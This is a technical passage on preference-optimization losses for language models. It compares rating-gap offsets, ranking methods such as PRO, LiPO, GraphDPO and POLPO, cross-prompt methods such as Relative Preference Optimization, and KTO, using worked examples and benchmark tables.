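If the margins are 0.5 and 0.3, the loss is −log σ(0.2) = 0.60. Training treats the offset as a fixed number because the policy could otherwise lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference. Unclipped offsets made training unstable, so the method clips the offset between zero and a chosen maximum and computes it with a slowly updated copy of the policy. Training takes 1.24 times as long as DPO for the same number of steps.

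Chittepu and colleagues tried two ways of choosing comparisons. "Iterative" sampling uses each pair equally often as the stronger one. Random sampling matches pairs at random, so strong preferences appear more often on the side of the loss that trains the policy. The table shows results for Llama-3.2-3B, with comparisons derived from UltraFeedback's scores. Win rates are against DPO, as judged by the reward model UltraRM.

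| Method | Ranking accuracy (%) | Win rate against DPO (%) | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.2 | – | 11.7 |
| Rating gap as offset | 71.9 | 61.3 | 12.4 |
| DPO loss multiplied by the gap | 72.1 | 53.7 | 11.0 |
| Preference comparisons, iterative | 80.0 | 57.8 | 12.3 |
| Preference comparisons, random | 71.1 | 62.4 | 14.2 |

The iterative version ranked held-out pairs far more accurately than any other method, but the random version wrote the best answers despite having the lowest accuracy in the table. The iterative version's accuracy rose on weak preferences and fell on strong ones. Replacing the judgments about strength with random labels lowered its win rate but not its accuracy, so the accuracy gain probably came from how it sampled the pairs.

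The same mismatch between ranking accuracy and win rate appeared when GPT-4.1 compared preferences drawn from only 5,000 pairs. Multiplying the loss by the gap gave the highest ranking accuracy, 64.0 per cent, but a win rate of 50.7 per cent against DPO. Using the gap as an offset gave the lowest accuracy, 61.3 per cent, and a win rate of 56.9 per cent. Random preference comparisons reached 62.2 per cent.

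The offset row in the table is also a separate test of Rating DPO, because the two losses are identical when β₁ = β, the best setting on Zephyr-7B. Its answers clearly beat DPO's when judged with UltraRM, but its lead on AlpacaEval 2 was only 0.7 points, about equal to the margin of error. UltraRM was trained on UltraFeedback, but Chittepu and colleagues found the same ordering with an independent reward model.

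### Wrong scores

To test robustness, Viano and colleagues swapped the two scores in 10 or 30 per cent of the pairs. On Llama-3.1-8B, this hardly affected Rating DPO at β₁ = 1/10 but quickly made it worse at 1/40. Adding random noise to the ratings led to the same conclusion on all three models, that β₁ should be larger when the scores are noisier.

These tests change the scores but leave the preference labels correct. Swapping the scores of a pair with a gap of 1.5 changes its offset from +1.5 to −1.5, so the pair has little effect on training. In UltraFeedback the scores also determine the labels, so a real scoring error can reverse the winner. Random swaps and noise also don't reproduce bias, where a judge makes the same mistake on many pairs.

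Fisch and colleagues found that distilled DPO did about as well as DPO and IPO on unbiased preference data, and significantly better on biased data. To guard against errors in any one reward model, the strongest version maximises the policy's worst-case improvement across a family of plausible ones. In practice this adds a KL penalty to the distillation loss. The approach helps only if at least one reward model in the family is reasonably accurate.

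Nvidia's controlled experiment shows that a learned reward model can fail badly. The policy generated new answers during training, and a reward model trained on the preference pairs scored them. Its scores kept rising while the true judge's scores fell. The 8B model's win rate was 58.5 per cent, compared with 77.9 per cent when the true judge supplied the scores. Training on a fixed set of answers gives the policy less opportunity to exploit the reward model's errors, but the targets can still be wrong.

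### The cost of measuring preference strength

Scores are easy to get when a model already rates the answers. Fisch and colleagues note that a reward model can score a fixed dataset once, in parallel, before training starts, and that it need not be the same size as the policy. Human scores are harder to collect. Two people may agree on which answer is better but disagree on the numbers, so a two-point gap can mean different things. For Llama 2, Meta avoided separate scores by asking people to rate how much better their chosen answer was on four levels, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure".

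Judging which of two preferences is stronger requires no rating scale, but the judge has to read up to two prompts and four answers for each decision. GPT-4.1 labelled 7.9 per cent of the comparisons as ties, and its judgements on the rest matched the order of UltraFeedback's rating gaps 75.4 per cent of the time. Chittepu and colleagues used only two comparisons per pair, and performance declined with too many comparisons.

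Developers can also collect ratings for only part of a dataset. ML-RDPO leaves out the rating term where no rating exists. With ratings for half of the pairs, it still did better than DPO on Mistral-7B. Rating DPO needs a rating gap for every pair, so developers would first have to estimate the missing ones.

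## Ranking more than two answers

Preference pairs often come from longer lists. MaPPO, for example, starts with eight scored answers to each prompt and trains on only the best and the worst. This leaves out six of the answers and 27 of the 28 possible comparisons.

Training DPO on all 28 pairs keeps the whole ranking but repeats parts of it. If A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C by transitivity, so the pair of A and C adds nothing to the order. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) object in *Beyond Pairs* that separate pairs also discard transitivity. This is only partly true, because the policy gives each answer a single implicit reward, βh(y), and so can't rank A above B, B above C and C above A.

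The pairwise probabilities still allow circular results, though. Suppose that β = 0.1 and that A, B and C have log-ratios of +5, 0 and −5, so their implicit rewards are 0.5, 0 and −0.5. The predicted win probabilities are 0.62 for A over B, 0.62 for B over C and 0.73 for A over C. Multiplying them gives the correct order a probability of 0.28. Circular results, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, have a total probability of 0.21.

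### Picking the best answer, then the next best

The Plackett–Luce model extends the Bradley–Terry model to rankings and gives no probability to circles. The judge first picks the best answer, and each answer's chance is proportional to e^r, where r is its reward. The judge then picks the best of the remaining answers in the same way, and so on. The probability of the ranking y_1, y_2, …, y_K is

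P = ∏_{k=1}^{K−1} exp(r(x, y_k)) / Σ_{j=k}^{K} exp(r(x, y_j)).

Now replace each reward with DPO's expression, βh(y) + β log Z(x). Every term in a fraction then contains the same factor, Z(x)^β, which cancels. Writing s_k for βh(y_k), the loss is

L = −Σ_{k=1}^{K−1} log [exp(s_k) / Σ_{j=k}^{K} exp(s_j)].

With two answers, this is the DPO loss. In the example, the judge picks A first with probability 1.65/(1.65 + 1 + 0.61) = 0.51 and then B with probability 1/(1 + 0.61) = 0.62, so the ranking has a probability of 0.32 and a loss of 1.15. If all three rewards were equal, its probability would be 1/6.

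The two losses also push the answers differently at the start of training. DPO on all three pairs pushes A up and C down equally hard and does not push B. The Plackett–Luce loss pushes A up by 0.67 and B up by 0.17, and pushes C down by 0.83.

### PRO

Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024) point out in *LiPO* that the original DPO paper includes the Plackett–Luce version but no experiments with it. Song, Yu and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of the idea in *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment*. Their method, PRO, uses the same sequence of choices but scores an answer by its average log-probability per token, without a reference model, as SimPO later did. It adds a supervised term on the best answer. It also scales the scores by reward gaps, so that the loss pushes only weakly against an answer that is almost as good as the one above it.

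Song and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B on Anthropic's dialogues, which have two answers per prompt, and then added a third answer from another model. One reward model ranked the answers, and a different one scored the results from 0 to 100.

| Answers per prompt | Fine-tuning on the best answer | DPO | PRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 48.8 | 52.8 | 55.4 |
| Three, one from Alpaca-7B | 57.7 | 59.3 | 58.7 |
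| Three, one from ChatGPT | 63.8 | 64.1 | 68.0 |

Much of the gain from longer lists seems to come from better answers. Adding ChatGPT's answers raised the score by 15 points even for plain fine-tuning, which trains only on the best answer in each list. When Song and colleagues kept only PRO's first comparison, between the best answer and all the others, the score on three-answer lists fell by 0.2 to 0.6 points.

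The supervised term and the gap scaling matter more. Removing either one changed the three-answer scores by at most a point, but removing both cut them from 58.7 to 32.3 and from 68.0 to 43.2. A ranking loss without a reference model seems to need at least one of the two.

### LiPO

The Plackett–Luce loss uses only the order of the answers. Liu, Qin and colleagues point out that it treats scores of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 in the same way as 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, and that it forces an order on ties. Their method, LiPO-λ, borrows a loss from research on search engines. It applies the DPO loss to every pair with different scores and gives each pair a weight:

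Δ_ij = |2^(ψ_i) − 2^(ψ_j)| × |1/log(1 + τ_i) − 1/log(1 + τ_j)|.

Here ψ is an answer's score and τ is its current position when the policy's implicit rewards determine the order. The weight is large when the scores differ a lot and when swapping the two answers would change the top of the list. For a policy that already has the right order, the weights are:

| Pair | Scores 0.99, 0.50, 0.01 | Scores 0.51, 0.50, 0.49 |
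|---|---|---|
| First and second | 0.305 | 0.005 |
| First and third | 0.706 | 0.014 |
| Second and third | 0.077 | 0.002 |

The main experiments used a T5 model with 770 million parameters and eight sampled answers per prompt. The table shows how often PaLM 2, as judge, preferred the model's answer to the reference answer in the dataset, and how often human raters chose each method's answer as the best of the three.

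| Loss | Reddit summaries, PaLM 2 (%) | Dialogue, PaLM 2 (%) | Summaries, human choice (%) | Dialogue, human choice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | 67.1 | 44.8 | 19 | 20 |
| Plackett–Luce | 67.1 | 43.3 | 16 | 20 |
| LiPO-λ | 68.3 | 47.9 | 40 | 27 |

The Plackett–Luce loss, which models the probability of a whole ranking, did no better than DPO applied to all pairs. LiPO-λ's weights helped, though only slightly on summaries when PaLM 2 was the judge, where the confidence intervals are about ±1 point. Most of the losses gave better results with lists of more than two answers, but only LiPO-λ kept improving reliably as the lists grew longer.

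### GraphDPO

A program that checks mathematical answers can only mark them right or wrong, so a list of eight contains many ties. GraphDPO, which Liu, Sun and colleagues introduced in May 2026, keeps the ties. For each prompt, it works as follows:

1. Sample K answers from the current policy and score them with a verifier, such as a set of unit tests.
2. Put answers with the same score in one group.
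3. Draw an edge from each answer to every answer in a worse group. Answers in the same group have no edge between them.
4. For each answer i that has at least one worse answer, compute

ℓ_i = −log [exp(s_i) / (exp(s_i) + Σ_j exp(s_j))],

where j runs over all the answers in worse groups.

5. Average these losses.

With a strict ranking, this is the Plackett–Luce loss divided by K − 1. With two answers and a clear winner, it is DPO.

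In one example from the paper, two of eight programs pass all the tests, three pass 60 per cent and three pass none. The graph has 21 edges. Each fully correct program is compared with six lower-scoring programs and each partly correct one with three, so at the start of training the loss is log 7 = 1.95 for each fully correct program and log 4 = 1.39 for each partly correct one. The failing programs have no loss of their own. Before averaging, the net pushes are +0.86 on each fully correct program, +0.46 on each partly correct one and −1.04 on each failing one.

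All the answers in a group have the same set of worse answers. A program can therefore add up exp(s) once per group and keep a running total from the worst group upwards, so the amount of computation grows in proportion to K instead of the number of edges. This saves little time in practice, because running the language model on each answer takes far longer than computing the loss. The experiments used a simpler K² loop.

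GraphDPO can also add a verified solution, such as the one in the dataset, as an answer ranked above every worse sample. Liu, Sun and colleagues call this anchoring. The verified solution has a separate loss of the same form. The weight of this loss starts between K/4 and K/3 and falls to 1 as the policy begins to produce correct answers itself.

The full loss also includes a KL penalty whose weight falls to zero. The paper estimates this penalty as the average log-ratio of the sampled answers. If training holds those samples fixed, the reference model's probabilities are constants and drop out of the gradient, so the penalty as printed can't pull the policy towards the reference model.

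### Results in mathematics and programming

Liu, Sun and colleagues trained two 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models. They used a reasoning model for GSM8K and MATH and an instruction-tuned model for the APPS programming problems. All the preference methods used eight answers per prompt. DPO trained on the best and worst answers, while SWEPO contrasts weighted sets of answers.

| Method | GSM8K (%) | MATH-500 (%) | APPS (%) |
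|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80.9 | 32.8 | 44.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 84.2 | 54.8 | 59.1 |
| GRPO | 85.6 | 84.0 | 68.7 |
| DPO | 87.1 | 82.7 | 68.4 |
| PRO | 88.8 | 82.3 | 68.8 |
| LiPO | 89.7 | 85.4 | 69.0 |
| SWEPO | 91.3 | 85.0 | 67.4 |
| GraphDPO | 92.4 | 87.4 | 72.9 |
| GraphDPO with anchoring | 92.8 | 88.9 | 73.8 |

GraphDPO leads on all three benchmarks. The reported spread over training seeds is small but leaves out the sampling error of the test set, which is about 1.5 points for MATH's 500 problems. The paper also doesn't describe how the baselines were tuned, although GraphDPO's β ranged from 0.002 on MATH to 0.5 on APPS. The starting score on MATH is probably low because reasoning models write long solutions and training cut them off at 2,000 tokens, so part of every method's gain may come from learning to finish within that limit.

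The PRO baseline is GraphDPO without tie groups or anchoring, so it forces an order on equally good answers. If three of eight answers are correct, 15 of the 28 pairs contain a correct and an incorrect answer, and the order of the other 13 is arbitrary. An ablation on GSM8K measures the effect of this forced ordering.

| Answers per prompt | PRO (%) | GraphDPO (%) | GraphDPO with anchoring (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
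| 2 | 86.7 | 88.8 | 91.8 |
| 4 | 88.3 | 92.0 | 92.1 |
| 8 | 88.7 | 92.4 | 92.8 |

With two answers per prompt, PRO and GraphDPO have the same loss on every pair with a clear winner, so GraphDPO's two-point lead must come from skipping ties or from chance. This lead is more than half as large as its lead with eight answers. Anchoring helps most when the list is short. Adding the same verified solutions to PRO with eight answers didn't help (88.3 per cent with them, 88.7 without).

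The gains on GSM8K and MATH can't come from a richer ranking, because answers there fall into only two groups. APPS allows up to 11 levels, but before training only 18 per cent of prompts produced three or more. The paper reports that GraphDPO's improvement over the starting model grew with the number of levels, from 16.8 points at two to 25.9 at three and 36.2 at four or more. This is weak evidence that the ranking itself helps, because the last figure comes from 13 prompts and the two-level group appears to include about 210 prompts on which all eight programs scored the same. Without the same breakdown for a baseline, the pattern could also mean that any training helps most on problems the model partly solves.

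### Two ways to treat equals

GraphDPO applies no loss between tied answers, whereas tie-aware losses pull their margin towards zero. The gap between two correct answers can still narrow under GraphDPO, because each is compared separately with the wrong ones. If two correct answers have implicit rewards of 3 and 0 and a wrong answer has −1, the push on the correct answer with the lower reward is 15 times as strong as the push on the other. The narrowing stops once both are well ahead of the wrong answer.

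The better treatment depends on what the tie means. If judges found two answers equally good, pulling the margin to zero uses that information. A tie from a verifier means less, because two correct proofs can differ in clarity and two wrong programs can fail for different reasons. There is then no reason to make the two answers equally likely relative to the reference model. However, GraphDPO gets no training signal from a prompt whose answers all tie, while a tie-aware loss could still use that prompt to limit the policy's drift. Liu, Sun and colleagues did not include a tie-aware loss among their baselines.

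Some answers are neither tied nor clearly ordered. GraphDPO ranks programs by the share of tests they pass, so a program that passes tests 1 and 2 beats one that passes only test 3. POLPO, the method in *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026), leaves such a pair unordered. It ranks one program above another only if the first passes every test the second passes and at least one more. The loss is the negative logarithm of the total Plackett–Luce probability of all rankings that agree with these comparisons.

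This total is an exact probability, which GraphDPO's loss generally is not. For example, if A and B tie above C and all three have equal rewards, the probability that C comes last is 1/3. GraphDPO instead multiplies two separate chances of 1/2 and gets 1/4.

In a small experiment, Yamashita and colleagues trained a policy to write a program that prints "Fizz" for multiples of 3, "Buzz" for multiples of 11 and "FizzBuzz" for multiples of both. The tests were the numbers from 1 to 60, of which only 33 needs "FizzBuzz". After about 150,000 sampled programs, GRPO with the pass rate as reward passed 98 per cent of the tests on average but almost never passed the test for 33. POLPO passed that test 99 per cent of the time. When the policy was trained with the same likelihood but programs were ranked by pass rate, as in GraphDPO, two of five runs failed to reach a 90 per cent success rate, while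 all five POLPO runs reached it. Yamashita and colleagues report that POLPO also beat its comparison-based baselines, including GraphDPO, on APPS and another programming benchmark.

### When near-duplicates split the vote

The Plackett–Luce model assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which means the odds of choosing one answer over another don't depend on what else is on the list. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF and IIA*, argue that preferences between texts violate this assumption. Suppose half of all people prefer dogs and half prefer cats. If the options are "dog", "cat" and "feline", half of people should choose "dog". But a model that gives the three words equal rewards predicts that only a third will.

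Training can produce the opposite mistake, where the model underrates answers because they are nearly identical. Suppose 60 per cent of judges like answers y_1 and y_2, which are nearly identical, and 40 per cent like y_3. Asked for one favourite, they choose y_1, y_2 and y_3 with probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The fitted model gives y_3 the highest reward, log(4/3) ≈ 0.29 above the others. At β = 0.1, the best policy would then raise the ratio of y_3's probability to y_1's to about 18 times its value under the reference model, although most judges prefer y_1 to y_3.

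Xu and colleagues produced this failure by training a reward model on answers to a single question, whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 wrote short answers and GPT-4 wrote more informative ones. GPT-4 also judged the answers and chose an informative one about 70 per cent of the time. The reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70 per cent of test pairs when each training example contained one answer of each kind, but in less than 50 per cent when each contained one short answer and three informative ones.

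They also prove that DPO can fail in this way when judges choose from three or more answers. The proof assumes two kinds of judges and a tie to the reference model that weakens as the data grow. Suppose the reference model writes the popular kind of answer 80 per cent of the time and judges choose from eight answers. By their formula, DPO then ends up producing only the unpopular kind unless at least 76 per cent of judges prefer the popular one. When judges choose between two answers, a simple majority is enough to prevent this.

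The problem depends partly on what the judges report. Xu and colleagues suggest converting a choice from a long list into pairs. This doesn't help in the example with three answers if judges name only a favourite, because y_3 then beats y_1 in 40 per cent of cases and loses in 30 per cent. Complete rankings do help in that example, because the Plackett–Luce model fitted to them predicts that y_1 beats y_3 with probability 0.67, close to the true 0.6. But if 60 per cent of judges prefer one answer and 40 per cent prefer seven near-copies of another, the same model gives each copy a 58 per cent chance of beating the more popular answer. DPO on all pairs from those rankings would recover the correct 40 per cent.

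Near-duplicate answers can also distort a reward learned from pairs when judges disagree, as Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) show in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*. The standard method orders answers by their average win rate against all the others. Suppose 60 per cent of judges rank A first, the other 40 per cent rank it last, and 75 per cent of all judges prefer B to C. A's average win rate is 0.60 and B's is 0.575. Adding a copy of C raises B's average to 0.63 and puts B ahead of A, although most judges still prefer A to B. Procaccia and colleagues propose giving less weight to answers that resemble others in the data.

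How much this affects the list methods depends on where their labels come from. GraphDPO's experiments avoid the main objection, even though its loss has the same form, because a verifier marks each answer separately and copies can't split a vote. PRO has a similar advantage when a reward model scores each answer separately, but it still has to put near-duplicates in some order. LiPO is more affected because it scores each answer by its average win probability within the list, so a copy of one answer can change the scores of the others.

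Duplicates also affect how strongly GraphDPO penalizes each error. Five copies of one wrong answer count five times in the sum over worse answers. This may be useful, because an error will appear many times among answers sampled from the policy only if the policy makes it often.

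## Comparing answers across different prompts, with weights

GraphDPO and the other list methods get more comparisons out of each prompt, but they only compare answers to the same prompt. Relative Preference Optimization (RPO) also compares answers to different prompts. *Relative Preference Optimization* gives the example of two related requests, one to explain photosynthesis and one to describe the importance of sunlight in plant growth, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. DPO makes one comparison per request. RPO also compares the preferred explanation of photosynthesis with the rejected answer about sunlight, and the preferred answer about sunlight with the rejected explanation of photosynthesis.

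The method assumes that a preferred response to one prompt is better than a rejected response to another, although no judge has compared them. It gives these extra comparisons less weight when the prompts have little in common.

### The contrast matrix

A GPU trains on a small batch of examples at a time. If the batch contains M preferred and N rejected responses, the method fills an M × N matrix with an entry for every combination:

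s_ij = ω_ij β[h(y_w,i) − h(y_l,j)],

where ω_ij is the weight of the comparison. The loss is the average over the whole matrix,

L = −(1/MN) Σ_i Σ_j log σ(s_ij).

Each log-ratio uses the response's own prompt. The method never computes how likely the answer about sunlight would be as an explanation of photosynthesis.

With paired data, M equals N and the diagonal of the matrix contains the comparisons that DPO uses. Eight pairs give 64 entries, of which DPO would use eight. With unpaired data, the responses marked as good and those marked as bad usually answer different prompts, and M and N can differ.

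The paper tries three kinds of weights:

- **Uniform.** Every entry gets 1/N.
- **Diagonal.** Entries on the diagonal get α and the rest of each row shares 1 − α equally. With α = 0.8 and eight pairs, each comparison between different prompts gets 0.03. This needs paired data.
- **Embedding distance.** A small language model turns each prompt into a vector, called an embedding, so that prompts with similar meanings have vectors that point in similar directions. If d_ij is the distance between prompts i and j, the weight is exp(−d_ij/τ), divided by the row's total so that each row adds up to 1. The temperature τ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance.

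The table is a worked example of one row with τ = 0.5. The last column shows the result when d is the cosine similarity of the two vectors (1 for identical prompts) instead of the cosine distance (1 minus the similarity).

| Prompt of the rejected response | Distance d | exp(−d/τ) | Weight | Weight using similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same prompt | 0 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.11 |
| Related prompt | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
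| Unrelated prompt | 0.9 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.65 |

The paper calls d a distance but writes it as cos(f(x_w), f(x_l)), the usual notation for similarity. Implemented literally, the printed formula gives more weight to pairs of answers from unrelated prompts. The paper's code subtracts the similarity from 1, which produces the intended weights.

Even with the right formula, τ = 0.5 is a weak filter. A prompt at distance 1 gets 14 per cent of the weight of an identical prompt. In a batch of eight drawn at random from 170,000 dialogues, the other seven prompts are likely to all be that far away, and nearly half of each row's weight then goes to comparisons between unrelated prompts.

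### What the weights do to training

The weight multiplies the margin inside the logistic function, so it also changes the effective β. In the row above, the same-prompt comparison has an effective β of 0.062 instead of 0.1, so the log-ratios must differ by 35 instead of 22 for a predicted win probability of 90 per cent. Relative Preference Optimization therefore lets the policy move further from the reference model than DPO does at the same nominal β.

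The extra comparisons have little effect at the start of training. Every margin is zero then, so the push on each preferred response depends only on the total weight in its row, which is always 1, and the push on each rejected response depends only on the total weight in its column. With uniform weights and paired data, each column also adds up to 1, so the first update is exactly DPO's update divided by N.

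The extra comparisons matter when the log-ratios have moved further on some prompts than on others. Suppose that, with uniform weights and β = 0.1, the log-ratios are +2 and −3 for one prompt's pair and −4 and −9 for another's. DPO treats the two pairs alike because both have a margin of 5. In the contrast matrix, the second prompt's preferred response (−4) ranks below the first prompt's rejected response (−3), so it gets an 18 per cent stronger push than the first prompt's preferred response. This counteracts likelihood displacement on prompts where it is worse than average, but not displacement that affects the whole batch equally, because subtracting the same amount from every log-ratio leaves the loss unchanged.

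### The missing partition function

Z(x) cancels only between answers to the same prompt. For different prompts, the difference in reward includes the term β[log Z(x_i) − log Z(x_j)], which the method leaves out.

Suppose that good answers have a reward of 1 and bad ones a reward of 0. On an easy prompt, the reference model gives the good answer 90 per cent of the time, and on a hard prompt 10 per cent. With β = 0.1, the best policy has these log-ratios:

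| | Good answer | Bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| Easy prompt | +0.1 | −9.9 |
| Hard prompt | +2.3 | −7.7 |

The true difference in reward between a good and a bad answer is always 1. Without Z(x), the calculated difference is 0.78 when the good answer belongs to the easy prompt and 1.22 when it belongs to the hard one. The order is still correct in both cases, but an error of 0.22 could reverse the order of two answers whose true rewards differ by less than that.

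Adding 5 to the reward of every answer to one prompt would not change any of DPO's predicted preferences, so labeled pairs of answers to the same prompt also don't show whether the better answer to a very hard question is better than the worse answer to an easy one.

*Relative Preference Optimization* defends omitting Z(x) on the grounds that similar prompts should have similar values of Z(x), and that for dissimilar prompts the small weight shrinks the error. (The appendix adds Z(x) to the log-ratio where the derivation gives log Z(x), but this doesn't affect the argument.) The first claim is doubtful because prompts can look alike and still differ in difficulty. "What is 11 × 12?" and "What is 1,137 × 1,248?" have similar wording, but a small model will answer the first correctly far more often. The second is true, but the weight shrinks the log-ratios by the same factor as the error, so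 a badly distorted comparison has less influence but is no more accurate. The paper lists the assumption of a constant Z(x) among its limitations and suggests that a neural network could estimate the term.

The method is easier to justify if we ignore the judges' reward and consider only the implicit reward βh(y), for which Z(x) always equals 1. It then assumes only that preferred responses should gain more probability, relative to the reference model, than rejected ones, even when the prompts differ. This is a reasonable rough rule, although a good answer to an easy prompt has little probability left to gain.

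### Asking judges to compare across prompts

Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, collected the missing labels by showing judges two prompts with one answer each and asking which answer better served its own prompt. In one example, one answer lists fruit in response to a request about fruit, and the other discusses sunscreen and litter and ignores its instruction. The judge prefers the list. Judges can also choose between two answers that each lost to another answer to its own prompt, whereas a good-or-bad label would be the same for both.

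People find it somewhat harder to compare answers to different prompts. Two human judges agreed on 62 per cent of comparisons between summaries of different posts, against 69 per cent for summaries of the same post. For dialogue, the figures were 68.8 and 70.1 per cent.

The method, Joint Preference Optimization, replaces each log-ratio with that of the prompt and answer together:

h(y) + log[π_θ(x)/π_ref(x)].

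Bansal and colleagues describe the second term, which Relative Preference Optimization lacks, as a correction for the probability of the prompt. If the RLHF objective covers the policy's distribution over prompts as well as answers, the best policy scales each prompt's probability in proportion to Z(x). The correction then equals log Z(x) plus a constant that is the same for all prompts, so the reward difference is exact. However, training can lower the loss by changing the probabilities the model assigns to prompts, which doesn't improve its answers.

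On Mistral-7B, Joint Preference Optimization beat DPO's win rate by 5.2 points on summaries and 3.3 points on dialogue. This suggests that comparisons across prompts can be useful when an annotator has made them directly.

### Tests of the three weightings

The main ablation in *Relative Preference Optimization* used Mistral-7B models trained on Anthropic's dialogues. GPT-4 then compared the models' replies to 256 test prompts with the dataset's preferred responses.

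| Training | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| DPO | 72.26 |
| Uniform weights | 68.36 |
| Diagonal weights, α = 0.8 | 69.92 |
| Embedding distance, unpaired data, τ = 0.75 | 75.00 |
| Embedding distance, paired data, τ = 0.5 | 78.52 |

The paper concludes that comparisons between prompts help only if the prompts are related. With 256 prompts, each figure has a standard error of nearly three points, and the best method's lead over DPO comes from 16 prompts. The unpaired result is also hard to reconcile with the paper's explanation. The embedding weights should be almost uniform in that setting, because there are no same-prompt comparisons and a random batch of eight contains few related prompts. Yet the unpaired run with embedding weights scored 6.6 points higher than the one with uniform weights.

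The lead over DPO could also come from the change in β. If the other prompts in a batch of eight are again assumed to be unrelated, a same-prompt comparison has a weight of 0.51, so its effective β is about half the nominal value. The paper also reports win rates at β = 0.5 and 0.8, which the table sorts by effective β.

| Method | Nominal β | Effective β, same prompt | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
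| Relative Preference Optimization | 0.1 | 0.05 | 78.52 |
| DPO | 0.1 | 0.10 | 72.26 |
| Relative Preference Optimization | 0.5 | 0.26 | 68.36 |
| Relative Preference Optimization | 0.8 | 0.41 | 63.67 |
| DPO | 0.5 | 0.50 | 64.85 |
| DPO | 0.8 | 0.80 | 58.59 |

The win rate falls almost steadily as the effective β rises, regardless of method. The run with diagonal weights fits this trend less well, because it scored below DPO despite an effective β of only 0.08. Training plain DPO at β = 0.05 would help separate the two explanations, but the sweep starts at 0.1.

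The same problem affects the test of batch size. With 2, 4, 6 and 8 examples per GPU, the win rates were 71.48, 74.60, 74.61 and 78.52 per cent. The paper attributes the rise to the larger matrix and suggests pooling examples from several GPUs. But a larger batch also spreads each row's weight over more entries. Under the same assumption about unrelated prompts, the effective β falls from 0.09 to 0.05 as the batch grows from 2 to 8 examples.

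The results on other models and tasks are mixed for the unpaired version and better for the paired one:

| Method | Dialogue, LLaMA2-7B (%) | Dialogue, LLaMA2-13B (%) | Dialogue, Mistral-7B (%) | Summaries, Mistral-7B (%) | AlpacaEval 2, Mistral-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.67 | 63.28 | 72.26 | 48.83 | 30.84 |
| KTO | 67.78 | 71.48 | 61.13 | 39.45 | 15.06 |
| Relative, unpaired | 61.33 | 70.31 | 75.00 | 50.39 | 31.24 |
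| Relative, paired | 68.75 | 72.66 | 78.52 | 50.00 | 38.88 |

On LLaMA2-7B, the unpaired version did worse than DPO. The paired version beat DPO on every test. Its clearest lead was eight points on AlpacaEval 2, which is unlikely to be chance with 805 prompts. On summaries, it led by only about one point.

The choice of embedding model and temperature made little difference. On LLaMA2-7B, three embedding models at three temperatures gave win rates between 65.2 and 68.8 per cent, all above DPO's. Computing distances from prompts and responses together raised Mistral's dialogue score from 78.52 to 80.86 per cent but lowered its AlpacaEval 2 score from 38.88 to 35.47. The lead over DPO on dialogue was 6.3 points when the models always picked the most likely token, the setting used in the tables, but 1.8 and 2.7 points at two higher sampling temperatures.

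### KTO: learning from single answers

Relative Preference Optimization can work without paired answers, but it still compares a good answer with a bad one. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) instead compares each answer with a reference point. The method, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, is named after the psychologists whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to such a point. Each training example has a prompt, one answer and a label of "desirable" or "undesirable", such as a user's thumbs up or down.

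The losses for the two kinds of answer are

L_desirable = λ_D[1 − σ(β(h(y) − z_0))],

L_undesirable = λ_U[1 − σ(β(z_0 − h(y)))].

The reference point z_0 is an estimate of the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. Sampling new answers to measure the divergence would be slow, so KTO pairs each prompt in a small batch with the next prompt's answer, averages the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs and replaces a negative average with zero. Training treats z_0 as a constant. If a policy raises the probability of desirable answers in a crude way that also raises its KL divergence, z_0 rises too and cancels some of the gain.

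The constants λ_D and λ_U correct for unequal numbers of desirable and undesirable answers. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend setting λ_D to between 10 and 15 times λ_U when there are ten undesirable answers for every desirable one.

KTO gives an answer the most gradient weight when h(y) = z_0, and less as h(y) moves away from z_0 in either direction. At β = 0.1, a desirable answer with a log-ratio 50 below the reference point gets less than 3 per cent of the maximum weight. DPO gives the most weight to the pairs it orders most wrongly. Ethayarajh and colleagues expect KTO's weighting to protect it from mislabelled examples, but they note that it could also stop the policy from learning difficult ones.

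Scoring answers separately does not prevent likelihood displacement. With β = 0.1, both λs equal to 1 and z_0 = 0, a desirable and an undesirable answer have a total KTO loss of 1.00 before training. The total falls to 0.88 if their log-ratios become +2 and −3, and to 0.89 if they become −4 and −9, so the loss is almost the same even though the desirable answer becomes less likely in the second case.

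KTO has a similar problem with Z(x). At the best policy, subtracting a prompt's own KL divergence from h(y) would remove log Z(x) exactly, leaving the difference between the answer's reward and the policy's average reward on that prompt, divided by β. But KTO uses one estimate of z_0 for all the prompts in a batch, so differences in log Z(x) between prompts remain. Like Relative Preference Optimization, KTO treats log-ratios from different prompts as comparable.

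In practice, KTO often works well. The table shows results after training a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model, Zephyr, on UltraFeedback.

| Training | GSM8K (%) | BIG-Bench Hard, reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 39.0 | 46.3 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO, both answers to each prompt | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO, one answer to each prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 |
| KTO without z_0 | 49.5 | 49.0 |

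In the fourth row, KTO uses half the data and no prompt has both a good and a bad answer, yet it still beats DPO by ten points on GSM8K. In another test, Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded up to 90 per cent of the desirable answers before training Llama-7B, and KTO still did better than DPO trained on all the pairs. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) describes KTO as well suited to limited or imbalanced feedback.

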